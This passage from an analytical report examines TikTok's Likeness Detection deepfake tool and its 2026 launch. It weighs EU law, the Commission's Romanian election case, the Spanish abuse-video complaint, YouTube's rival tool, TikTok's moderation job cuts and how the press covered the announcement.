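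The EU's Court of Justice might read the exemption more narrowly than the guidelines, which aren't binding. In *Lindqvist*, a 2003 data protection case, the court held that publishing information about people on the open internet wasn't a purely personal activity. That case concerned a different law with different wording, so it doesn't settle the question, but a video meant to change how strangers vote doesn't seem "purely personal". Until a court rules, the best protection against deepfakes made by private individuals is the mark that the provider has to add even when the exemption applies.

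Satirical deepfakes must still be disclosed, but the disclosure can be discreet as long as it is clear to viewers. This lighter rule applies only if the satire is evident to the people who see it. Under the guidelines, an AI-altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock their policies qualifies. Ambiguous content does not, and a deepfake that mixes jokes with information falls under the ordinary labelling rule. The pension video would almost certainly not qualify as satire, because it looks like a real announcement and contains nothing obviously absurd.

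### Does any of this require Likeness Detection?

None of these rules requires a platform to alert the person shown in a deepfake. The label and the watermark mainly serve viewers, and a reporting system helps the person depicted only after somebody has found the video. In the pension example, TikTok could meet its specific duties under both laws and the candidate might still hear about the video from a journalist.

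Likeness Detection also covers much less than the law does. The European Commission counts a realistic video of a person as a deepfake if that person could plausibly exist, even if they don't. A party that posted a video of an invented pensioner complaining about the government would have to label it, but the tool couldn't find it. A platform that only wanted to comply with the deepfake rules would spend money on better labels and detection for all AI content before it built a face search for people who sign up.

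There is still a reasonable legal argument for the tool. Article 35 requires effective measures, and labels alone may not be enough against a video that spreads widely in the last days of a campaign. If TikTok's own assessment identifies fakes of candidates as a serious risk, the company needs to show what it did about them. An optional tool can have legal value, since nearly everything on the Article 35 list is optional too. But the argument depends on evidence that the tool works, and TikTok hasn't published any.

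TikTok launched the tool first in the United States, where neither EU law applies, which suggests that EU law isn't the only reason for it. In the coverage, TikTok doesn't cite the law as its reason either. AFP mentions the AI Act's rules in its own words after quoting Scapolo on elections, and Kitson writes only that TikTok's efforts "align with" the Act.

EU law therefore explains the checking page fairly well, but its connection to Likeness Detection lies mostly in how TikTok presented the tool. Protecting creators from impersonators has some value to a regulator. Because TikTok offered the tool to politicians in the months before several national elections, it can also list it in its next risk assessment as a measure against a harm that the DSA names. TikTok had a particular reason to want such a measure on record, because the Commission had been investigating its handling of election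 risks since December 2024.

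## The Romanian case and the other EU proceedings against TikTok

TikTok held its London forum while several European authorities were investigating it, which gave it a reason to show that it was taking precautions. The Commission had an open DSA case about TikTok's handling of elections. During 2026 it had also issued three sets of preliminary findings that TikTok breaks the DSA, which TikTok can contest before any decision. In Spain, prosecutors had just filed a criminal complaint over videos of child sexual abuse. TikTok may have launched Likeness Detection, or at least presented it as protection for elections, to relieve this pressure.

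Of these proceedings, only the DSA case about elections has the same subject as the launch. It grew out of Romania's 2024 presidential election.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Polls had put him far lower, and he reported spending nothing on a campaign that ran largely on TikTok.

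On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified documents setting out what Romania's intelligence services and interior ministry believed had happened. The domestic intelligence service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. Almost 800 of them had been created in 2016 and had done very little until that November. Coordinated accounts can make a video look popular by liking, sharing and commenting on it. TikTok's recommender system, the software that chooses what each person sees next, may then show the video to many more real people.

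The documents also alleged that influencers had praised Georgescu, or described an ideal president who resembled him, without telling viewers that this was paid election material. One TikTok user had allegedly given $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted him. TikTok has banned paid political advertising since 2019, but the ban is hard to enforce when somebody pays an influencer privately. Later in December, the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns.

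Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the run-off. The authorities excluded Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone. The allegations about TikTok call for similar caution, because little of the evidence behind them is public.

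Deepfakes played a small part in the Romanian case. The Constitutional Court objected to undeclared funding and to the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign, but it didn't identify any deepfake that had misled voters. In October 2026, a Commission spokesperson summarised the allegations as massive disinformation campaigns amplified by bots (automated accounts).

Likeness Detection would probably have made almost no difference in the Romanian case. The videos that made Georgescu famous mostly showed the real Georgescu, and the tool is designed to find only AI-made content. Any alerts about AI-made videos of Georgescu would have gone to Georgescu himself, who gained from the attention. The other candidates would have received alerts about fakes of themselves, but not about the thousands of accounts promoting him.

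### The Commission's case and what was new in October 2026

Romania sent the Commission classified documents shortly after the first round. The Commission asked TikTok for information immediately, and on 5 December 2024 it ordered the company to preserve data about election risks. It opened formal proceedings on 17 December.

The case concerns how TikTok manages the election risks of its recommender system, especially when coordinated or automated accounts exploit it. It also concerns TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content. The Commission did not announce deepfakes as a subject of the case, but it could probably examine them under the DSA's general duty to reduce election risks.

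Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, discussed the case with Romanian journalists in Brussels on 8 October 2026. In the resulting coverage, Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026) led with the possible fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, while DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) began by reporting that the Commission had opened an investigation. By then the case was almost 22 months old, and the 6% limit had been in the DSA since 2022.

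Regnier described one new development, a "working framework" with TikTok under which the Commission was asking for considerable evidence. The phrase is vague, but it suggests that the two sides had agreed on how TikTok would hand over material. Regnier also said that every other election in Europe now contributes to the inquiry, since it can provide further evidence of how TikTok behaves when people vote. Agerpres doesn't report when the Commission began using other elections this way.

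The remark about other elections matters more for the London launch than the headlines about a fine, because it means TikTok's conduct during the 2027 elections in Estonia or France could count for or against it in a case that began with Romania. TikTok therefore has a reason to prepare visibly for those elections even if it thinks the Romanian allegations are wrong.

Regnier also said that the Commission doesn't mind who wins elections, but would of course prefer "a European party". This stated preference is unlikely to reassure Romanians who considered the annulment political.

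A fine was not imminent. The Commission would first have to issue preliminary findings on elections and let TikTok respond, and Regnier had announced no such findings. The maximum fine, 6% of annual revenue, would be about $11 billion if ByteDance earned the $186 billion it reportedly hoped to reach, at most, in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Actual fines can be far lower. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking other parts of the DSA, almost 17 months after its preliminary findings.

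### What TikTok removed and changed

TikTok gave its account of the election in a report of 2 April 2025, which it had to submit as a signatory of the code of conduct on disinformation. Agerpres writes that TikTok reported removing six covert influence networks in 2024 that had specifically targeted people in Romania. The number of networks is a poor measure of how well TikTok protected the vote, because a network can have a few dozen accounts or many thousands, and removing one in December would have been too late for the first round.

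On 24 April 2025, ten days before the first round of the new election, TikTok (2025) announced several changes. It had opened an election centre in the app the week before, was starting a media literacy campaign with Romanian media companies, and had let more Romanian authorities and expert organisations use its dedicated channels for reporting content. The election centre opened rather late compared with the Czech one, which opened a month before polling day that autumn.

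Wider access to the reporting channels could help against coordinated accounts, because outsiders sometimes notice them first. But the announcement doesn't mention the recommender system or influencers who hide payments, which are central to the Commission's case. It doesn't mention deepfakes either. If TikTok had thought in spring 2025 that fake videos of candidates were the main lesson of the annulled election, the announcement would have been the natural place to mention them.

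### Three sets of preliminary findings in 2026

The Commission's other DSA findings against TikTok in 2026 concern how the app affects its users, above all young ones. On 6 February the Commission provisionally found that features such as infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode", and said TikTok should change the app's design. It considered TikTok's existing measures, including screen time limits, insufficient. TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every means available.

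In July the Commission accused TikTok of failing to meet the DSA's safety standards for minors. It cited risks such as cyberbullying and predatory behaviour, as MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reported on 28 July. The parental controls that TikTok announced in London are much more relevant to these findings than Likeness Detection is.

The third set came on 6 November, two weeks before the launch, and concerned the "rabbit hole" effect of the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos. The more someone watches a certain kind of video, the more of it the feed shows them. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

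The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that they obtained internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that TikTok's technique for mixing other subjects into the feed doesn't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (Euronews, 2026).

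None of this concerns elections, but the November findings have some bearing on the Romanian case because both are about the recommender system. One official told journalists that the Commission had enough information without access to the exact algorithm. This is speculation, but investigators who can show how the feed responds to someone who watches sad videos might also be able to show how it responds to thousands of accounts that all like the same candidate.

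In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok rated the risk that includes rabbit holes as "medium" once its safeguards were in place. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok supported this rating with figures for videos it had removed under its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the main safeguard against rabbit holes deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the removal figures can't show whether it works. Isola adds that TikTok measured its tools for users by how many people adopted them, not by their effects.

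### The Spanish dispute

On 9 November, three days after the rabbit-hole findings, Maldita.es published its investigation into child sexual abuse on TikTok. It had identified at least 1,000 explicit videos with over 48 million total views, according to El Español's *La Fiscalía denuncia a TikTok por presuntos casos de abuso sexual infantil* (2026). Maldita.es' *Denunciamos a TikTok vídeos de abuso sexual infantil explícito en su plataforma* (2026) describes how the foundation reported a sample of 50 to TikTok as illegal content and TikTok removed only five.

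Sira Rego, Spain's minister for youth and children, met the foundation and then TikTok on 10 November. The ministry asked TikTok to remove all the material, cooperate with prosecutors, explain why 45 reported videos had stayed up and present a plan to fix the problem. The ministry also suggested that TikTok suspend its activity in Spain, according to Maldita.es' *El Ministerio de Infancia pide a la AEPD suspender cautelarmente TikTok* (2026). Headlines saying Spain demanded a suspension slightly overstate this, because it was one ministry's suggestion and TikTok had no duty to follow it. Rego said TikTok agreed to keep talking but didn't commit to any specific measure.

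Rego also asked the AEPD, Spain's independent data protection authority, to order a suspension. In urgent cases, the GDPR lets a national authority act without waiting for the Irish regulator that normally supervises TikTok, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months. A temporary ban on processing data would in practice have stopped TikTok from operating in Spain. If the AEPD had ordered one immediately, TikTok could have been offline there during the general election of 29 November.

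The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, declined to block TikTok. The next day, its *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos ante la difusión en TikTok* (2026) described the courts as the natural place to decide on restricting access to a service. The authority asked TikTok for information and planned to block specific links after examining the evidence, according to laSexta's *Protección de Datos requiere información a TikTok por los contenidos de pederastia* (2026). On 13 November, Spain's chief prosecutor for cybercrime filed a complaint with a Madrid court and requested the immediate removal of the videos. According to Peña's *La amenaza de bloqueo sobrevuela TikTok* (2026), a judge could still have blocked TikTok, but experts thought a block might just move the abuse to other platforms.

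On 16 November the AEPD (2026) closed its file to avoid interfering with the criminal case. It said it would pass its information to the Irish regulator and the Commission, so the videos could also become a DSA matter. When the London forum opened later that week, the attempt to get an emergency suspension had failed but the criminal complaint was still pending. Maldita.es' *Un juzgado de Madrid abre diligencias bajo secreto* (2026) reported on 3 December that the Madrid court had since opened an investigation, which it is conducting in secret.

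The Spanish investigation was prominent at the forum, though Deutsche Welle doesn't say whether TikTok or the journalists brought it up. Richey's remarks on child abuse material had nothing to do with elections. The new parental controls were more relevant to that material than Likeness Detection was, although letting parents see whom a child messages doesn't remove abuse videos.

The investigation should still interest politicians considering enrolling, because Likeness Detection helps them only if TikTok acts on their reports. Maldita.es in effect tested that step with some of the most clearly illegal material there is, and TikTok acted on one report in ten. The sample was small, and TikTok may well handle reports from politicians differently. But a prime minister's complaint about a fake speech is usually harder to judge than a video of child abuse.

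### Does the pressure explain the launch?

TikTok was already testing Likeness Detection in the United States in July 2026, about four months before the rabbit-hole findings and the Spanish investigation, so neither can have prompted TikTok to develop the tool. They probably didn't determine the launch date either, because a company normally plans an international press event more than two weeks ahead. They could have affected what TikTok chose to emphasise at the event.

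The Romanian case and the findings on addictive design came early enough that they could have influenced the tool's development. But a tool designed to satisfy the investigators would presumably address their complaints.

| Source of pressure | Where it stood at the forum | About elections? | What would address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian case | Open since December 2024, no preliminary findings announced | Yes | Finding coordinated accounts and hidden paid promotion |
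| Addictive design | Preliminary findings of February 2026 | No | Changing features such as infinite scroll |
| Protection of minors | Preliminary findings of July 2026 | No | Safer accounts for minors |
| Rabbit holes | Preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 | No | Changing how the feed chooses videos |
| Child abuse videos in Spain | Criminal complaint of 13 November 2026 | No | Finding and removing the videos |

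Likeness Detection does none of the things in the last column. In July, TikTok promised to get better at detecting accounts that mass-produce AI videos about politics, which comes closer to addressing the Romanian allegations. But the tool it linked to the elections, when it spoke in London, was Likeness Detection, which searches for faces.

It is more plausible that regulatory pressure influenced how TikTok presented the tool. TikTok already had it, so presenting it as protection for the 2027 elections took little effort, and even mild pressure would have been reason enough. Only six weeks earlier, Regnier had said that other European elections count as evidence in the Romanian case. TikTok also let Scapolo, who deals with governments over European elections, link the tool to the elections. This is what one would expect if regulators were part of the audience, though a company that simply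 cared about elections might have done the same.

The tool may not help TikTok with the Commission, because a launch in November 2026 can't undo any failure in November 2024. If TikTok later reports how many politicians have enrolled, Isola's objection about the rabbit-hole safeguards will apply again, because enrolment measures adoption and not effect. The Commission would learn more from the number of fakes the tool found before a vote and how long TikTok took to deal with them.

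If TikTok offered Likeness Detection as a formal commitment to settle the Romanian case, that would be much stronger evidence for this explanation than the closeness of the dates. TikTok has settled two earlier DSA cases by making commitments that the Commission made binding. In 2024 it withdrew the TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU, and in 2025 it agreed to make its advertising more transparent.

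## The business reasons: YouTube's earlier tool and fewer human moderators

TikTok would probably have built Likeness Detection even if no European country were voting in 2027. YouTube started testing a very similar tool in December 2024, and people who make a living from their videos want one regardless of elections. TikTok also spent 2025 cutting jobs in the department that looks for harmful videos, which gave it a reason to prefer a system that has someone else check videos first.

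### YouTube started with creators

YouTube developed its tool with Creative Artists Agency, a large American talent agency. According to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025), the early testers included the YouTube star MrBeast and the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee. YouTube widened access in April 2025. In September it announced that it would offer the tool to everyone in the YouTube Partner Program, which lets creators earn money on the platform.

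An AI copy of a popular creator can promote products the creator has never used, or take some of the creator's audience. Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, told Axios that creators could already ask for the removal of AI fakes of their face or voice, and that the new technology would "scale that protection". YouTube modeled the technology on Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted music and video in other people's uploads.

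In March 2026, more than a year after first testing its deepfake detection tool, YouTube opened a pilot to a selected group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* quotes Leslie Miller, a YouTube vice president, as saying the expansion was about "the integrity of the public conversation". YouTube wouldn't say who was in the group, even when reporters asked about President Trump.

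YouTube then widened access quickly. In April it opened the tool to celebrities and their agents, including celebrities without a YouTube channel, as it announced in *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May it began extending access to all creators aged 18 or over. Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) explains that YouTube counts virtually any eligible user as a creator, so the change covered almost every adult on the platform.

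TikTok was catching up with YouTube when it began its own test two months later. Many creators post on both platforms, and they had been able to search for fakes of themselves on YouTube but not on TikTok. Like YouTube, TikTok started with creators, and its US spokesperson talked about unauthorised uses of "a creator's likeness". Politicians became eligible at the worldwide launch in November.

YouTube's experience also suggests that most of what such a tool finds is harmless. By March 2026 creators had asked YouTube to remove relatively few of the videos it had shown them, and Hanif told Axios that most turned out to be "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". YouTube was considering letting people earn money from videos that used their likeness. That could suit a singer whose fans make AI clips, but a candidate would be unlikely to want advertising revenue from a fake speech.

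### How the two tools compare

The details of YouTube's tool below come mainly from its help page as of April 2026, shortly before YouTube opened the tool to all adults, so some may have changed.

| | YouTube | TikTok, worldwide version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enrol | Almost any adult user, but not in every country | Verified creators, politicians, other public figures and large accounts |
| Identity check | By Google, with a government ID and a selfie video | By an outside company |
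| What the software searches | Each new upload, once | AI-generated content; new uploads only in the US test |
| Voices | Not yet; YouTube planned to add them in 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| What the person can do | Ask for removal on privacy or copyright grounds, or archive the match | Report the video or account |
| Who decides | YouTube, which may refuse | TikTok's safety teams |

The most important difference for elections may be which videos each tool searches. YouTube warns enrolled people that their matches may include real footage of them, such as clips from their own videos that someone else has uploaded. This suggests that YouTube's software relies less than TikTok's on first recognising a video as AI-made. If so, it might catch a very convincing deepfake that TikTok's would miss, but enrolled people would have more matches to check.

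YouTube's tool also lets campaign staff do most of the work. The candidate has to record the selfie video, but the managers and editors of their channel can review the matches and request removals. A candidate could enroll in a few minutes and leave the daily checking to a press officer. TikTok hasn't said whether it allows this. YouTube's identity check can take up to five days, so a candidate who enrolls in the last week before a vote may be too late.

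YouTube is more open about face data than TikTok has been in Europe. It keeps an enrolled person's face template for up to three years after they last signed in, and deletes it if they turn the tool off. It admits that finding enrolled people means scanning everyone else's face, including children's. It says it discards those scans immediately, and it relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for them. Legitimate interests can justify ordinary data processing under the GDPR, but they aren't among the exceptions for biometric identification. YouTube's position therefore depends on its claim that the software can't identify anyone who hasn't enrolled. TikTok will probably need a similar argument.

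### Meta's narrower version

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, matches faces mainly to catch fraud. Meta's *Testing new ways to combat scams* describes a system for catching ads that use a public figure's picture to lure people into scams. When Meta suspects an ad of doing this, its software compares the face in the ad with the public figure's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If they match, Meta checks whether the ad is a scam and removes it if so, without the public figure having to review anything.

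This works for a fake finance minister selling cryptocurrency, but not for a fake speech in an ordinary post. Meta also has a tool that lets creators find copies of their short videos, and in March 2026 it was testing additions to help them report impersonators. But the tool looked for duplicate videos, not unauthorised uses of a person's likeness, according to Ammon News' *Facebook makes it easier for creators to report impersonators*.

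Finding copies can still be useful in politics. In autumn 2025 a deepfake showed the British MP George Freeman leaving his party for another. At a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing on 24 March 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026), the chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Meta why it could find every copy of a Beatles song but not of the Freeman video. Meta's Rebecca Stimson answered that people edit and manipulate such videos. Onwurah didn't believe this. The comparison is fair once a platform knows about a fake, because it then has an original to match, as it does with a song. It works less well for a new deepfake, where the software has only the person's face to match.

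### The job cuts in Berlin and London

Ali Law, TikTok's policy director for northern Europe, told the hearing that the company ran "sweeps" for the Freeman video when it came to light and found nothing specific. Such a search can start only after someone has told the platform about the fake. By then, TikTok had finished a large cut to its trust and safety department, which writes and enforces the rules on what people may post.

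TikTok planned to cut about 165 of its 400 jobs in Berlin. Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that tracks working conditions, records that 150 of them were in trust and safety and 15 in the live video division, and that AI or outside contractors were to take over the work. Staff held a one-day strike in July 2025 to protest against being replaced with AI (Desmarais, 2025), and went on strike again in September. The trade union ver.di said ByteDance had trained the AI models.

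TikTok put more than 400 London jobs at risk in August 2025. *TikTok accused of 'backtracking' on safety commitments* (Carroll, 2025) reports that moderators in Dublin said their jobs were also at risk. Law later told MPs that the changes had affected staff in south-east Asia. TikTok completed the cuts at the end of 2025.

Law gave Parliament the company's reasons in two letters and at the hearing. In October 2025 he wrote that the plans were "solely designed to improve the speed and efficacy" of moderation, and that most of the people affected weren't front-line moderators, according to The Independent's *TikTok urged to clarify how it will moderate content*. At the hearing he said some of these people had labelled material for training AI, work that technical progress had made unnecessary, while others had taught moderators how to interpret the rules.

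An open letter from British union leaders and safety campaigners, the TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, described the same cuts very differently. It said TikTok was "effectively ending content moderation in London" and replacing skilled staff with unproven AI and badly paid workers abroad. It also accused TikTok of union-busting, because the company announced the cuts eight days before staff were due to vote on union recognition. The timing looks bad, but TikTok was already cutting jobs in Berlin, so the vote can't explain the whole plan. The letter also argued that there was no business case for the cuts, since revenue in the UK and Europe had grown by 40%. That growth shows TikTok could afford the moderators, but it could still have gained from cutting them.

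MPs mostly objected to the lack of evidence. Law wrote in November 2025 that the evidence pointed to faster and more effective moderation, but TikTok didn't give the committee its data or its risk assessment. Onwurah said the company had "come up empty", according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). Law told the hearing in March that TikTok had shared some of the data with Ofcom, the British regulator.

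### TikTok's figures on automation

TikTok tells its critics that software removes more harmful content, and does so sooner. Jacobs reports in *TikTok boss defends AI use* that up to 85% of the content TikTok removes is taken down without human input. Law also told MPs that moderators now see 76% less of the most graphic material, which is a real benefit to them.

After the hearing, Law sent the committee a letter with figures comparing the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024. In it, TikTok (2026) reported removing about 2.8 million videos for misinformation, up from 1.3 million. The share removed within 24 hours rose from 87.8% to 93.7%, and the share removed before anyone had watched them rose from 80.1% to 93%.

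These are large improvements, and speed matters a lot in the last days of a campaign. But the London cuts finished only at the end of that quarter, so the figures can't show how TikTok performs without those staff. Removals could also have risen because people posted more misinformation. Law acknowledged in the letter that removals can go up for many reasons, including elections and new technology.

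Even with 85% of removals automated, people still have a lot of work. TikTok removed 175 million videos in that quarter, so at least 26 million removals involved a human, or nearly 300,000 a day.

### Why the person in the video looks first

A face search could add a lot to that workload. Suppose 10,000 people enrol and the software finds five possible fakes of each person a day. If moderators spent one minute on each of the 50,000 matches, TikTok would need more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If the enrolled people looked first and reported only one match in 50, moderators would have 1,000 videos to judge, enough work for about two people. These numbers are invented, but YouTube's creators did ask for few removals.

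The person depicted checks posts without pay, which suits a company that wants to rely less on moderators. Meta's system for scam ads shows that a platform can also do the checking itself, at least for a narrower set of posts. TikTok still needs people to handle the remaining reports, which will include difficult cases such as satire. Law said the reorganisation lets specialists concentrate on "areas of nuance".

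There is no direct evidence that TikTok built the tool to save on moderation. AFP mentions the job cuts in its report of the launch, but doesn't quote anyone at TikTok connecting them to the tool. Asking the person in the video would make sense even on a platform with plenty of moderators. Matching YouTube is the better-supported commercial motive, because TikTok's tool closely resembles YouTube's and started with the same users.

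### What creators don't explain

Neither motive gives TikTok much reason to talk about elections. Politicians are a small group of users, and TikTok bans political ads, so they can't buy any. If TikTok wanted to keep creators, it would naturally have focused the launch on them, as some of the trade press did.

Advertising is a weak commercial link between the tool and elections. Law told MPs that TikTok's business depends on advertising and that advertisers want to appear somewhere safe and trustworthy. A scandal over a faked candidate could scare some of them away, but so could a faked celebrity or a fraudulent investment video. Advertisers' concerns also don't explain why TikTok had its government relations lead for European elections present the tool. When YouTube announced its own pilot for politicians, it wrote about civic debate in general and didn't name any election.

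## How officials, researchers and the press reacted

Almost nobody outside TikTok commented publicly on the launch. News searches naming the European Commission, members of the European Parliament and AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, returned press reports about the tool but no statement from any of them. A search of the French press gave the same result. There is less evidence on whether Arcom, France's media regulator, or Greek authorities, political parties, fact-checkers and digital rights groups commented. AFP, APA and Chen quote only TikTok's Scapolo, but a Greek party could have commented on its own website without the international press reporting it.

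This silence is weak evidence of what regulators think, because the Commission was investigating how TikTok handles election risks and TikTok could have cited any praise in its defence. Spanish ministers and prosecutors did speak about TikTok in November, but about child abuse videos.

Politicians' reactions would be more useful, because Likeness Detection protects only people who enrol. The agency reports don't name any politician who has signed up or plans to, which may be because many of them couldn't enrol yet.

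The timing of the coverage may also explain the lack of outside voices. The Singapore broadcaster CNA had AFP's report online at 5:56 on Friday morning, London time, about 20 minutes after the Israeli site mako published its own account. Several newsrooms published within an hour of each other, before dawn on the day after an event, which suggests that TikTok had briefed reporters under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. If so, regulators and researchers had seen nothing to react to when journalists wrote the first reports. But the Irish article by Kitson doesn't quote any outsiders either, though it was published three days after the launch.

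### How far one agency report travelled

Much of the coverage comes from the same AFP reporting. The Canadian stations CP24 and CTV ran AFP's English report, and Noovo Info's *Contenus générés par l'IA* (2026), from the same Canadian media group, is AFP's French version. *TikTok : lancement d'un outil de détection de deepfakes* (2026), from the French trade publication Satellifacts, credits AFP alongside its own writer. Utusan Malaysia's *TikTok lancar alat kesan deepfake tokoh terkenal* (2026) has a foreign desk byline, but its first sentence is a Malay translation of AFP's.

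Euronews published its own article, *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026), under a reporter's name and in 13 languages. These included French, Italian and Greek, so voters in all three countries that AFP names could read about the tool in their own language. The 13 versions also count as one report.

Two later articles seem to share a different source, most likely TikTok's press release. Kitson's is credited to the business site Business AM. The Ukrainian legal weekly Zakon i Biznes published *Полювання на дипфейки* (2026) a day earlier. Both list the same four ByteDance apps and the same file size limits, and present the facts in nearly the same order. AFP's report has none of these details and doesn't mention the public checking page.

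Some coverage outside Europe was confusing. *Antes de las elecciones europeas 2027* (2026), from the Peruvian broadcaster Panamericana Televisión, called the elections "elecciones europeas", the phrase Spanish speakers normally use for the European Parliament vote. Prensa Mercosur's *Italia — TikTok lança ferramenta para identificar deepfakes de políticos e figuras públicas* (2026) put Italy first in its headline, although TikTok made the announcement in London.

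The mistake is worse in the Swiss trade magazine article *Tool spürt Deepfakes von Promis auf* (persoenlich.com, 2026), which is based on AFP and the Swiss agency SDA. It says TikTok launched the tool with a view to next year's "Europawahlen", the German word for European Parliament elections, which aren't due until 2029. The article also leaves out Italy, France and Greece, so readers can't discover the error from the article itself. In its last sentence, somebody reports deleting an unnecessary comma from the original. This reads like a chatbot's reply to a proofreading request, though a human editor could have written it.

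Translation also removed some of Scapolo's caution. In English, Scapolo said the tool would help find "potentially AI-generated content that has been shared potentially without their consent". AFP's French version drops the first "potentially", which presents the content as definitely AI-generated. APA's German version drops the second, which presents the lack of consent as certain. Kitson drops both, and writes that politicians can check for AI-generated media that uses their likeness without permission. These small changes make a tool that produces leads for a person to check sound like one that identifies violations.

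### What reporters added to the announcement

AFP added context that TikTok had little reason to offer. It reported that the EU's transparency rules had begun to apply in August, that YouTube already had a similar tool, and that TikTok had said in 2025 that better technology would let it cut moderation jobs. It also wrote that AI had become more important in moderation "as operators look to save money on human checks". This remark, about social media companies in general, was the closest AFP came to suggesting a commercial motive.

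The French version adds that TikTok said in July it was tackling accounts that post only AI-made videos. Biometric Update described the measure at the time as a promise to test better detection, so the French version makes it sound further along.

Readers of the shorter versions missed most of this context:

| Report | EU labelling rules | YouTube's tool | TikTok's moderation cuts | TikTok pays AFP |
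|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, English | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noovo Info (AFP, French) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| persoenlich.com (SDA and AFP) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| APA | No | No | No | No |
| Kitson | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zakon i Biznes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chen | No | No | No | Names AFP as a partner, but not the payment |

The job cuts appear only in the two full AFP versions. In AFP's French text, the paragraphs about moderation come before the one about YouTube. The Swiss article includes YouTube but not moderation, so somebody must have chosen to drop moderation rather than just trimming the story from the end. The choice could have been innocent, because the job cuts are less obviously connected to a deepfake tool than YouTube's version of one is.

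Coverage of the EU rules became less accurate as it spread. AFP wrote that deepfakes and other AI-generated content have to be labelled, which is a fair summary for a short news item. The AI Act does not require a platform that merely hosts a video to label it, and only one of TikTok's two new tools, the checking page, is closely connected to the Act. Zakon i Biznes nevertheless wrote that the Act obliges platforms to mark any artificial content clearly, and that both tools are connected to it.

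The same article says nine EU countries will hold election campaigns within 12 months, but doesn't list them or give a source. Its illustration is AI-generated, as the caption discloses.

The biggest omission from all seven reports in the table is the Commission's investigation in the Romanian case. It seems more relevant than YouTube's tool to a story about TikTok protecting elections. Without it, readers had no reason to wonder whether TikTok's announcement was also aimed at regulators.

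AFP made TikTok's explanation still easier to accept by stating the company's aim as fact. It wrote in its first sentence that the platform "seeks to curb AI-generated disinformation" before next year's elections, without attributing the claim to TikTok. The French version does the same. TikTok may well have that aim, but the report's only evidence for it is the company's own statements.

### TikTok's payments to AFP

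AFP ends its report by disclosing that TikTok pays it and more than a dozen other fact-checking organisations to verify videos that may contain false information. The arrangement covers several countries, but AFP doesn't name them or say how much TikTok pays.

The payment creates a conflict of interest, since AFP was reporting on a customer's product and its report became the main source for the rest of the press. There is little sign that this softened the article, which mentioned the job cuts and the fact that YouTube had acted first. An agency trying to please TikTok would probably have left both out. The article lacks outside comment and omits the Romanian case, but so do reports by outlets with no known payments from TikTok. Haste and reliance on the company's material explain these faults at least as well as the payment does.

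The disclosure was less effective once other outlets reused the story. AFP put it in the last sentence, and editors usually shorten agency reports from the end. The Swiss version credits AFP as a source but omits the disclosure, so its readers can't take the payment into account. Chen writes that AFP is one of TikTok's fact-checking partners and that these partnerships "carry particular weight" before the 2027 elections, but doesn't mention that TikTok pays for the work.

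The payments also limit who can judge the tool independently. Fact-checkers know better than almost anyone which election fakes spread on TikTok, so they are natural people to ask whether Likeness Detection will help. But readers would be right to discount somewhat any praise from a fact-checking organisation that TikTok pays, and to find its criticism more convincing, because criticising the tool could put that money at risk.

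### Did anyone try it?

None of the seven reports describes a test of either tool. This is understandable for Likeness Detection, because a newsroom would have needed an enrolled person and an AI-made video of them on the platform, and TikTok was still opening access in stages. A journalist with a large enough account could eventually have tested it by enrolling and having a colleague post a labelled AI clip of them.

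The checking page is much easier to test because anyone can use it without an account. A reporter could have made a short clip in CapCut, cropped it, saved it again and uploaded it to see whether the page still recognised it. A second clip, from another company's generator, would have shown readers what the page misses. Both tests together would have taken perhaps half an hour. Zakon i Biznes linked to the page but reported only what it is supposed to do. The press therefore gave the public no information about how well either tool works beyond what TikTok had provided.

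### The case for the tool

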